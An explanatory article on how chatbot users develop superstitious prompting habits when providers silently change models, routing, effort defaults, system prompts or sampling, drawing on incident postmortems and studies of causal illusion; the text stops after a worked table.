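# How users form superstitious prompting rituals when AI models change without notice

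## Prompts, chatbots and the idea of a superstition

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude takes text from a user, called a prompt, and replies with text. People who write prompts every day form opinions about how to write them, such as that politeness helps or that a particular closing sentence makes the answer more careful. Some of these opinions are correct and some are superstitions. Users have unusual trouble telling which, because companies often change their chatbots without changing the names, and the same prompt can produce different answers even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

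Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rewrite a job application and gets a flat page that leaves out half of her experience. She sends the request again, adding "This is very important to my career" at the end, and the new version is good. Within a month she ends most of her prompts with that sentence, even when she is asking for a recipe.

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the sentence as its lead example of an emotional phrase that improves a model's answers, though *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually change accuracy only slightly. The user in the scene need not know about either paper. She got a bad answer without the sentence and a good answer with it, which looks like a comparison. It would be a fair one if the sentence were the only difference between her two requests,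 but in a modern chat product it almost never is.

### What lies between the prompt and the answer

The product is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and which don't change while people use the model. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. Their names can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to one snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI offers developers an alias called chat-latest, and its *Changelog* lists new snapshots for that alias on 7 October and 24 November 2026.

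The menu labels in the apps behave much like aliases. OpenAI tells its enterprise and university customers that the model under the label "Instant" can change as newer models roll out. One label can also cover several models on the same day. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol for paying users and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna for everyone else, but according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. Two friends who swap advice about the current ChatGPT may therefore be talking about different models.

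The model always receives a user's prompt together with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or developer that users usually do not see. Every conversation in Claude's apps starts with a system prompt that supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises it periodically. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions used when web search is on. A user who turns on web search therefore changes the instructions as well as the tools, and cannot read the new instructions. The revisions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send requests from their own software, so a phrase that a programmer tried there may have a different effect or no effect in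 the app.

The model also receives the conversation so far. If the user in the scene typed her second request in the same chat, the model received her first request, the flat page it had produced, and then the request again, which is a different task from the original with or without a sentence about her career. Newer models can receive more than the visible messages. In the API, OpenAI by default gives its GPT-5.6 models the available reasoning from earlier turns, which older models did not get.

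A new chat can also carry over information from earlier ones. Claude has a memory that persists between chats, and according to Anthropic's *Release notes* it is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. Neowin reported that ChatGPT can also use saved memories and past chats to personalise an answer. A phrase that seems to work for one person may work partly because of what that person told the chatbot in an earlier chat.

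A router, software that decides which model or server handles a request, may also sit between the user and the model. When GPT-5.5 was the main model in ChatGPT, a user who picked Instant could get an answer from the slower Thinking model, because ChatGPT switched automatically when a request looked complex. The Decoder reported that many users had found the routing opaque from its launch, and OpenAI later moved the automatic switch into a settings menu. By autumn 2026, users of GPT-6 chose the level themselves on a slider, but some automatic switching remained. According to OpenAI, a user on the $200 plan who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level, so the same prompt goes to a different model once the allowance runs out.

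Reasoning effort is the setting behind that slider. Many current models produce long intermediate working before they answer, and the effort setting controls how much. The scale in OpenAI's API can run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. In the Claude app, a user can change the level in mid-conversation, starting with the next response, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Most people never change it, so they get the default, which varies by model. Anthropic's *Effort* lists "high" as the default for Claude Opus 5 and "medium" for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who moves to the newer model and sets nothing therefore drops one level. If the answers then seem thinner, the developer could easily but wrongly blame the wording of the prompts.

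The software around a model can change even when the weights and every visible setting stay the same. Anthropic says that the router, the safety classifiers (filters that check for harmful content) and the sampling software can change under a fixed model name, and that updates to them occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

### Why one prompt gives several answers

Sampling is the source of variation that matters most for the scene, because it is used for nearly every answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, so a different pick in the opening line can change the rest of a letter.

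Temperature is the number that sets how adventurous the draw is. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching text, illustrates it with the prompt "Suggest one unconventional name for a cat", run three times at each of three temperatures on the same model:

| Temperature | One run | Another run | A third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington | Sir Whiskerflame | Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington |
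| 0.7 | Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington | Sir Whiskerflame of the Midnight Snack | Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington |
| 1.4 | SpaghettiOs | Zorblax | Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews |

The wording of the prompt had not changed, but a user who disliked the answer "SpaghettiOs", added a plea about her career and then got "Zorblax" would have felt that the plea had an effect.

The arithmetic is short. The model gives each candidate token a score $z_i$. The software divides every score by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities:

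$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.2, the top word has more than 99 percent and the others almost never appear. At 1.4, the probabilities are about 58, 28 and 14 percent, so one of the two lower-scoring words is chosen in roughly two draws out of five. The scores are the same in all three cases, and temperature changes only how often the less likely words are chosen.

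Answers still vary a little at a temperature of zero, even though the software always picks the most likely word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the way servers process many people's requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different total. Occasionally that is enough to change which word is most likely, and therefore the answer a user gets.

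Many people cannot set the temperature to zero. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature even from developers, so its users have to accept some variation in its answers.

The career sentence is also hard to judge because any change to a prompt can change the answer, even a change that means nothing. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns developers that a single extra space can be enough. So the fact that the answer was different once she added the sentence is no evidence that the sentence helped. She would need to show that answers with the sentence are better on average than answers without it, and a single pair of letters provides very little evidence about an average.

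### Rituals, superstitions and folk theories

A prompt ritual is a phrase or habit that users repeat because they believe it improves answers, whether or not it does. The career sentence is a ritual by the end of the month, and it would be one even if it worked every time.

A superstition is a belief that an action brings about a result when tests show that it does not. A phrase in a prompt is superstitious only if it has no effect, and nobody can tell whether it has one from how silly or sensible it sounds. Here "no effect" means that any effect is too small to notice in use, since no test can show an effect of exactly zero.

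A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that people build and use to decide how to act. One example is "It tries harder when it knows the stakes are high", which would lead a user to add the career sentence to a prompt. Folk theories can be right. A subscriber on the $200 plan who suspects that ChatGPT switches to an older model after heavy use is correct about GPT-6 Pro. A ritual can also exist without any theory. Many people paste in a closing line because it was in a template a colleague sent them, and have never wondered what it does.

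A ritual can also work while the user's theory about it is wrong, if the phrase affects the answer by some route that she has not imagined. Her success then strengthens her belief in the theory, and she uses it to invent new phrases that do nothing. Whether a phrase helps also depends on the model, the task and the settings, so a habit that was sound on last year's model may have no effect on this year's. A sensible habit can therefore become a superstition when the provider replaces the model, even if the user does nothing differently.

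Careful wording is not always superstitious. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) discusses how prompting got a reputation as "dark magic" despite its large part in the development of language models. That reputation is unfair to much of what users do. Telling a chatbot how long the letter should be, or pasting in the job advertisement, gives it information it did not have. The doubtful cases are phrases like the career sentence, which add nothing about the task.

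### Three situations that look alike

The user in the scene got a bad answer, added a sentence to her prompt, and then got a good answer. At least three different events would have looked the same to her.

The system may have changed between her two requests. An alias may have moved to a newer snapshot, or her allowance may have run out and another model taken over. An engineer may also have fixed a fault, as when OpenAI corrected how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images in September 2026 without renaming either model. In that case, the old prompt would also have worked better if she had sent it again.

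The answer may also have improved by chance, with the model, instructions and settings all unchanged. People usually change a prompt after a disappointing answer, so even an ordinary answer to the new prompt often looks like an improvement.

Or the wording mattered. The career sentence shifted the probabilities towards better letters, and would do so again tomorrow.

What she should do next depends on which explanation is right. If the wording mattered, she should keep the sentence. If it was chance, she could drop the sentence and, when the stakes are high, ask for the letter twice and choose the better one. If the system changed, the sentence is irrelevant, and other habits she built around the old behaviour may also be out of date. The causes can also combine, as when a phrase helps a little on a day when the model is also new. When the sentence later seems to stop working, the same three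 causes could explain the decline, but she will be tempted to look for a stronger sentence. Her two letters are not enough to identify the cause, and most of what follows is about how to tell these situations apart.

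## How a chatbot changes without notice

The user who added a sentence about her career could not rule out that the chatbot had changed between her two requests. Providers have explained several such changes in detail, so it is possible to compare what happened inside the system with what users saw.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one in which a provider noticeably alters how an AI system behaves towards its users and does not publicly disclose the change. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts even if the model's weights stay the same, but a new model released with notes does not. The change may be in the model, in the system around it, or in the surface, meaning the app or connection people use to reach it. The best-documented cases are changes to the system around the model.

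### Where the changes happen

A provider can replace a model's weights without changing its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered programmers a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the name had referred to several different models. Google's Vertex AI cloud service has an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. In a chat app, users tend to notice a new version by its change in manner. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 without renaming it, and said that the new version had a more measured tone and put the most important information first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Three months later, GPT-5.5 Instant, which used fewer emoji, became ChatGPT's default model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even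 subtle changes of tone can trigger a backlash. Paying users could keep the previous Instant model for three months, so they could compare the two.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the scores the model gives candidate words. On an easy request, where one word is far ahead of the rest, a user would probably not notice a difference. In a long calculation or a large piece of code, small errors have more chances to add up. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) reports that in August 2026 some DeepSeek users complained that certain providers served a "nerfed" (weakened) version of the model. That is plausible, because companies can run the same downloadable model at different precision, but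 users' impressions alone cannot establish it.

A new system prompt can affect every kind of request at once. If the provider adds an instruction to be brief, recipes and job letters both get shorter the same day. A user whose old prompts now produce less detailed answers may add "be thorough" to them. The phrase may well help, but only while the provider's instruction is in place.

Safety classifiers in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can send a flagged request to a less capable model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a Codex subscriber wrote that the tool suddenly became much slower one afternoon in February and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The likely cause was a fault that made OpenAI's filter mistakenly flag some users for suspicious cybersecurity activity.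 *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a one-line command that prints the name of the model that answered. Most people who use ChatGPT in a browser never see a log that could confirm a similar suspicion.

When a router sends requests to the wrong model, the chatbot seems clever on one question and careless on the next. In *Model selection not being honored*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had selected GPT-5.2 Thinking complained that translations and grammar fixes seemed to come from the faster Instant model. The user may have been right, but a reasoning model that spent very little time on an easy request would have looked much the same.

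Lower reasoning effort usually means faster, shallower answers. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, counts three models and six effort levels in GPT-5.6, which makes 18 combinations before any other settings. Few people keep track of which combination they are using, and a preset can change it for them. In October 2026, OpenAI told subscribers that a default preset might switch for some of them from GPT-6.1 Sol at Light effort to GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium. Users also can't reliably judge effort from speed. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a user saw the thinking time on similar tasks fall from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15, and could not tell whether the model had become faster or was reasoning less.

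The software also controls how much of a long conversation the model receives. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written by Tibo (2025) on behalf of OpenAI's Codex team, explains that when the window is nearly full, Codex has the model summarise the conversation, then clears the conversation and continues from the summary. After this process, called compaction, the model no longer has anything the summary left out. A user might then see the model contradict a decision from an hour earlier or repeat work it had finished.

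A chatbot can behave differently in different products, even under the same model name. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user tried similar tasks on one account and found the reasoning worse in ChatGPT's regular Chat mode than in its Work mode. Behavior can also vary by device. When OpenAI added a thinking-time control for GPT-5 Thinking, a choice made on the website did not at first carry over to the phone app, according to release notes reproduced on the site Devicebase. A user who got worse answers on her phone could easily have blamed the shorter prompts she typed there.

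### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which Claude reads and edits files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many of its users complained that it had become worse. On 23 April the company published its explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes:

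| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

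Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February at high effort, and some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and it also helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic made medium the default and told users why in a dialog inside the product.

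Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with startup notices, a visible effort selector and the return of the keyword "ultrathink", but most users stayed on medium effort. After more complaints, the company restored high effort as the default on 7 April. Announcing a change evidently does not ensure that people connect it with what they later experience. Someone who clicks past a dialog on Monday may not think of it when the tool misses an obvious bug on Thursday.

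The second change was meant to save time and money for people who returned to an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long enough pause, the cache expires and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided that the software would remove the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, then continue as normal.

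A bug made the software remove the older reasoning on every later turn as well. If a programmer took a 90-minute lunch break in the middle of a repair, each request after she returned kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If she sent a message while Claude was still using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

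Rewording her prompt could not have restored the missing reasoning, but a new session would have worked normally until she left it idle for an hour. If she had happened to try a new phrase when she opened one, the phrase would have seemed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's engineers had access to the code but could not at first reproduce the behaviour users were describing, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and it appeared only in stale sessions. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them because it hid the fault in most sessions.

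The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (when it runs a command or edits a file) and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

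A drop of that size is real but hard for one person to notice. A model that had been completing 80 of every 100 tasks would now fail two or three more. A programmer who gave it ten tasks a day could see no extra failures in all four days, or several by chance. The episode is also good evidence that wording can matter, since two short sentences about length made the code measurably worse.

### Why the decline looked broad and inconsistent

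According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule. Until 25 March, only the lower effort default was active. It then overlapped with the caching bug until 7 April, and the bug continued alone until 10 April. None of the three changes was active for nearly a week after that, and then the length limit took effect. A heavy user could have seen Claude Code get worse twice, recover in two steps and get worse again, all in under seven weeks.

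The changes that spring did not affect everyone, so two colleagues could have honestly given opposite reports on the same afternoon. A programmer who had manually set effort to high would not have been affected by the new default, and one who never left a session idle for an hour would not have triggered the bug. Programmers who used Claude through the API were unaffected throughout, so anyone who tested the complaints there would have found nothing wrong.

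The schedule could also make a useless phrase look effective. Suppose a user who had always kept the default settings began on 8 April to end each prompt with "Take your time and do this properly". Claude Code would have been better that week than the week before, because Anthropic had raised the default effort level on 7 April. Even after comparing dozens of tasks from before and after, she could have wrongly credited the phrase with the improvement, because the two changes came only a day apart.

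Anthropic began looking into reports of problems in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. The company says users helped it find them by sending reports through the product or posting specific, reproducible examples.

### Three bugs in late summer 2025

A similar confusion had occurred in August and early September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped. Anthropic serves the model on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and aims for equal quality on all three.

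Starting on 5 August, one of the faults routed some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of the company's account, this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

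Another configuration error, this time on the TPU servers, caused faults as the models produced tokens, and some answers contained words in the wrong language. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The remaining fault was in sampling. Before the software draws the next token at random, it can narrow the choice to the few highest-scoring candidates, a step called top-k. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this step on the TPUs, and an error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, made it go wrong. The error could affect requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because the fault came after the scoring, an answer could go wrong even when the weights gave the right token the highest score.

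Anthropic explained that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to any single cause. Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the faulty routing was "sticky", meaning that a session that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got long runs of poor answers, while others got hardly any. On Google's Vertex AI service, Anthropic put the share of misrouted requests at less than 0.0004 percent, so customers there had good reason to be puzzled by the complaints.

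Anthropic's tests missed the decline too. The company explained that this was because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not look at the answers people were unhappy with.

Anthropic did not announce that it had found and resolved two bugs until 9 September 2025, five weeks after the older one had begun. In its status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company listed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Until Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September, an Opus user who had seen a few strange answers in late August could not check whether they came from a fault, from chance or from her own prompt.

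### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The next day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Difficult questions had presumably stayed with the fast model. People who tried GPT-5 during the outage were judging it without a working router, but the product had the same name after the router was fixed.

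After OpenAI repaired the router, it still determined how often users got the stronger model. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), free users' use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months. But this hurt the number of daily users, because many people preferred a quick answer to a better one.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan to a reasoning model. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model themselves, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. A free user whose difficult questions had gone to the reasoning model in November could type the same words a month later and get a quick answer from a different model.

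The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described the removal as quiet, although OpenAI had put it in its release notes. The removal could still surprise the many people who never read release notes, and the app gave them little reason to suspect that their difficult questions had ever received special treatment.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

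In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained that Codex had become worse. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time, and their answer was less clear-cut than Anthropic's. Tibo reported on 31 October that the team had found several small problems and gradual changes in how people used the tool, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

OpenAI removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse than the rest. Evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The engineers also found that the software had started adding two extra newline characters near the description of the model's tools, but concluded that these did not affect performance. They ruled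 out the changes to Codex's prompts over the previous two months as a cause of decline.

Users had also connected more external tools to Codex over time, and in OpenAI's evaluations Codex did better with simple setups and short conversations. So a programmer whose results were getting worse may have partly caused the decline by adding tools she thought were improvements. She would have had trouble seeing this because each addition was small and the decline was gradual.

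During the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a product on or off for some users, and was removing 80 more. With that many flags, two people could easily have been using slightly different versions of Codex without knowing it.

OpenAI's public notices in 2026 were much shorter. On 15 May, OpenAI reported on its status page that it was investigating complaints of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". It applied a fix a little over eight hours later and marked the issue resolved on 17 May, according to the copy in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The entries confirm a problem but don't give its cause or identify the affected users. Anyone who had changed her prompts that weekend could not have told from them whether the new wording had helped.

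### Do providers weaken models on purpose?

Many users suspect that companies release a strong model, win customers with it, and then quietly make it worse to save money. In one week of August 2026, The AI Downside collected complaints that Perplexity, an AI search service, had "gotten lazy", that Claude had become terse, and that Codex users were reaching their limits sooner. Some people believe that companies switch to a cheaper or more heavily quantized model at busy times of day.

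In 2025, Anthropic said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in April 2026 it repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. An OpenAI employee wrote on a public forum in 2026 that the company does not switch to heavily quantized models under high load, though it often adjusts ChatGPT and Codex to improve them. Another participant asked whether this statement still allowed for lightly quantized models.

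Several of the documented faults began as attempts to make the system faster or cheaper, including the caching change and the approximate top-k step. The faults themselves do not look much like cost-cutting, though. Inserting words in the wrong language saves no money, and the caching bug of March 2026 made users' sessions more expensive because Anthropic's servers had to reprocess text they could otherwise have reused. Efficiency work continues. In July 2026, OpenAI described improvements that had raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent, and said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to tune the way its servers run. Users benefit when such work succeeds, but each change can introduce a new fault.

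The lower effort default is harder to reconcile with the denials. Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results, and chose it anyway. The company can fairly say that it did not degrade the model, because the weights were the same and anyone could switch back. But users who never touched the setting got worse answers because of a deliberate decision. Much of the disagreement is about whether "the model" means the weights or the product people pay for.

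OpenAI's removal of ChatGPT's router is the clearest case of a company giving people a cheaper model by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described it as a cost cut that OpenAI was betting people would not notice. The decline in daily use suggests another motive, since many free users did not want to wait. OpenAI could have had both motives, because the fast model was cheaper and more popular.

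Users most often allege that companies secretly weaken their models at busy hours, but none of these cases shows this, and one incident suggests otherwise. On the morning of 10 February 2026, demand for GPT-5.2 exceeded OpenAI's available capacity for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) reported that conversations failed for about 105 minutes and that it turned some requests away to recover. If the company routinely covered shortages with a weaker model, fewer conversations should have failed. OpenAI also updated the style of GPT-5.2 Instant that day, so a subscriber who was locked out in the morning and found the answers different in the afternoon could easily have assumed the two were connected.

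One incident cannot settle the matter, and nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure routing, because none of the nine providers they studied shows in its API responses which route a request took. The user who compared ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes had the same problem. Other people had claimed to find signs of a smaller model in the technical data behind their chats, but the user admitted being unable to verify this. A subscriber who suspects that the model gets weaker every evening may be wrong, but the provider gives her very little information to check it against.

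## How chance successes become rules about wording

A user who cannot find out what the provider has changed has to judge her phrasing by the answers that follow it. Psychologists studied this kind of judgment long before chatbots existed. In many of their experiments, animals or people receive rewards regardless of what they do, and the experimenter watches whether they start to behave as if their actions caused the rewards.

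### Rewards that come regardless

The best-known of these experiments comes from *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

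Skinner argued that the food happened to arrive while the bird was making some movement, so the bird repeated it. The more often it did so, the more likely it was to be making that movement when the next food arrived. The habits could last a long time without reward. After Skinner switched off the food for a bird that had taken to hopping from side to side, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. He compared the pigeons' habits to the rituals people use to change their luck at cards.

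The career sentence could take hold in much the same way. Once the user ends most of her prompts with it, most of her answers follow it, so most of her good answers do too.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure with more detailed records and came to doubt his explanation. Four of their pigeons received food on a timer, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals in others, while Simmelhag noted what each bird was doing. In the early sessions, three of the four spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on any other activity, so this behaviour coincided with food most often. It should have grown stronger if Skinner was right, but the birds abruptly stopped doing it and pecked at the wall around the opening instead. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in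 any earlier session.

Pigeons naturally peck at food. The turning and wing-flapping, which look more like rituals, mostly happened soon after a food delivery, when no more food was due. Birds that had to peck to be fed showed much the same pattern. Coincidence with food therefore cannot fully explain the behavior, because the birds already had their own tendencies when they entered the cage.

Users have their own tendency to try phrases that would influence a person. "This is very important to my career" would affect a human colleague, so people think of typing it, and it has many chances to coincide with a good answer. A phrase like "seven green umbrellas" has almost none because hardly anyone types it. This is only an analogy, but it would explain why prompt rituals tend to sound like things one might say to a human assistant.

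Adult humans do not pick up such habits as readily as Skinner's pigeons appeared to. In an experiment the psychologist Koichi Ono published in 1987, 20 students sat in front of three levers and received rewards on a timer, whether or not they pulled a lever. The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour, and concludes that the effect does not appear to be very common. It also criticises many of the human experiments for relying on what people said about causes instead of what they did.

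People are more likely to persist with a useless action when a useful one regularly follows it. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (1963), people could press two buttons, only one of which ever produced a reward. They often kept pressing the other one too, because a rewarded press on the working button frequently came soon afterwards. When the experimenters imposed a delay between a press on the useless button and any reward for the working one, the useless presses became rarer or stopped. Prompts have no such delay, so a user who adds a plea and pastes in the job advertisement at the same time may keep both, even though the advertisement alone could have produced the improvement she sees.

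### Measuring whether a phrase helps

Contingency, written ΔP, is the success rate with an action minus the success rate without it. For a phrase in a prompt, that is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{good answer} \mid \text{phrase}) - P(\text{good answer} \mid \text{no phrase})$$

Suppose the user keeps count for a month. She gets 60 good answers and 20 bad ones with the career sentence, and 15 good answers and 5 bad ones without it. Both success rates are 75 percent, so ΔP is zero and her record contains no evidence that the sentence helps. But she will remember the 60 times a good answer followed it.

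The psychologist Helena Matute and her colleagues have studied this mistake, which they call the illusion of causality. In a typical experiment, participants read the records of fictitious patients one at a time. Some patients take a drug and others don't, but the same proportion recover in both groups. Many participants still conclude that the drug works. The illusion is strongest when most patients recover and most take the drug.

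Both conditions are common with chatbots. Most answers to everyday requests are good enough, and a person who likes a phrase puts it in nearly every prompt, so she rarely sees what happens without it. A 1996 experiment by Matute suggests a remedy. Participants tried to stop unpleasant noises that ended regardless of what they did. Those who acted as they pleased responded at almost every opportunity and believed they had some control. Matute told others to respond only about half the time, and they judged their lack of control more accurately. Similarly, a user who left the career sentence out of every other prompt could compare the answers she got with and without it. The evidence for this advice comes from studies of noises and imaginary drugs, but comparing success rates works the same way for prompts.

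### Adding a phrase after a failure

Suppose that 60 percent of retries succeed whatever the user types, and that 1,000 users each respond to a bad answer by adding a phrase and trying again. The phrase appears to work for 600 of them. If everyone uses it for two more retries, 216 users will see three successes in a row (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent). After five retries, about 78 will have seen only successes. The success rate without the phrase is also 60 percent, so ΔP is zero for all of them.

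None of those 216 people has reasoned stupidly, because three successes right after a failure look like good evidence. Each person sees only her own results, and she would need to know about the other 784 users to recognise that her run was ordinary luck.

*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, reports that refining a request over several rounds of dialogue can significantly improve the output. A user who adds a phrase in the same chat may therefore credit the phrase with an improvement that came from the extra round.

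Adding phrases only after failures distorts the record further. Suppose a heavy user sends 1,000 requests without the phrase, and the success rate is 60 percent with or without it. She is satisfied with 600 answers and retries the other 400 with the phrase, and 240 of those succeed. She now has 240 examples of a request that failed without the phrase and worked with it. She has no examples of the opposite, because she never resends a request that has already worked. If she had resent her 600 successes with the phrase, 40 percent of them would have failed, giving her 240 opposite examples that exactly cancelled out the first 240.

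Keeping written records does not necessarily solve this problem, and can make a harmless phrase look harmful. Suppose half of her requests are easy and succeed 90 percent of the time, and half are hard and succeed 30 percent of the time. The overall rate on first attempts is still 60 percent. But 350 of the 400 failures are now hard requests and 50 are easy, so only 150 of the retries succeed, or 37.5 percent. A spreadsheet would show a success rate of 60 percent without the phrase and 37.5 percent with it, while she would remember 150 cases in which the phrase seemed to rescue a failed request. Both impressions are wrong, because the phrase has no effect and the success rate is lower with it only because she used it on a harder mix of requests.

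### When a repair gets mistaken for a phrase

Hidden changes, such as the repairs to Claude Code in spring 2026, can produce a false ΔP even when every request is equally hard. Suppose a provider quietly fixes a fault and the success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. A user sends 100 prompts before the repair, 20 of them with a phrase she is trying out, and 100 afterwards, 80 of them with the phrase.

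| Period | Good answers with the phrase | Good answers without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| After the repair | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Both periods | 74 of 100 (74%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

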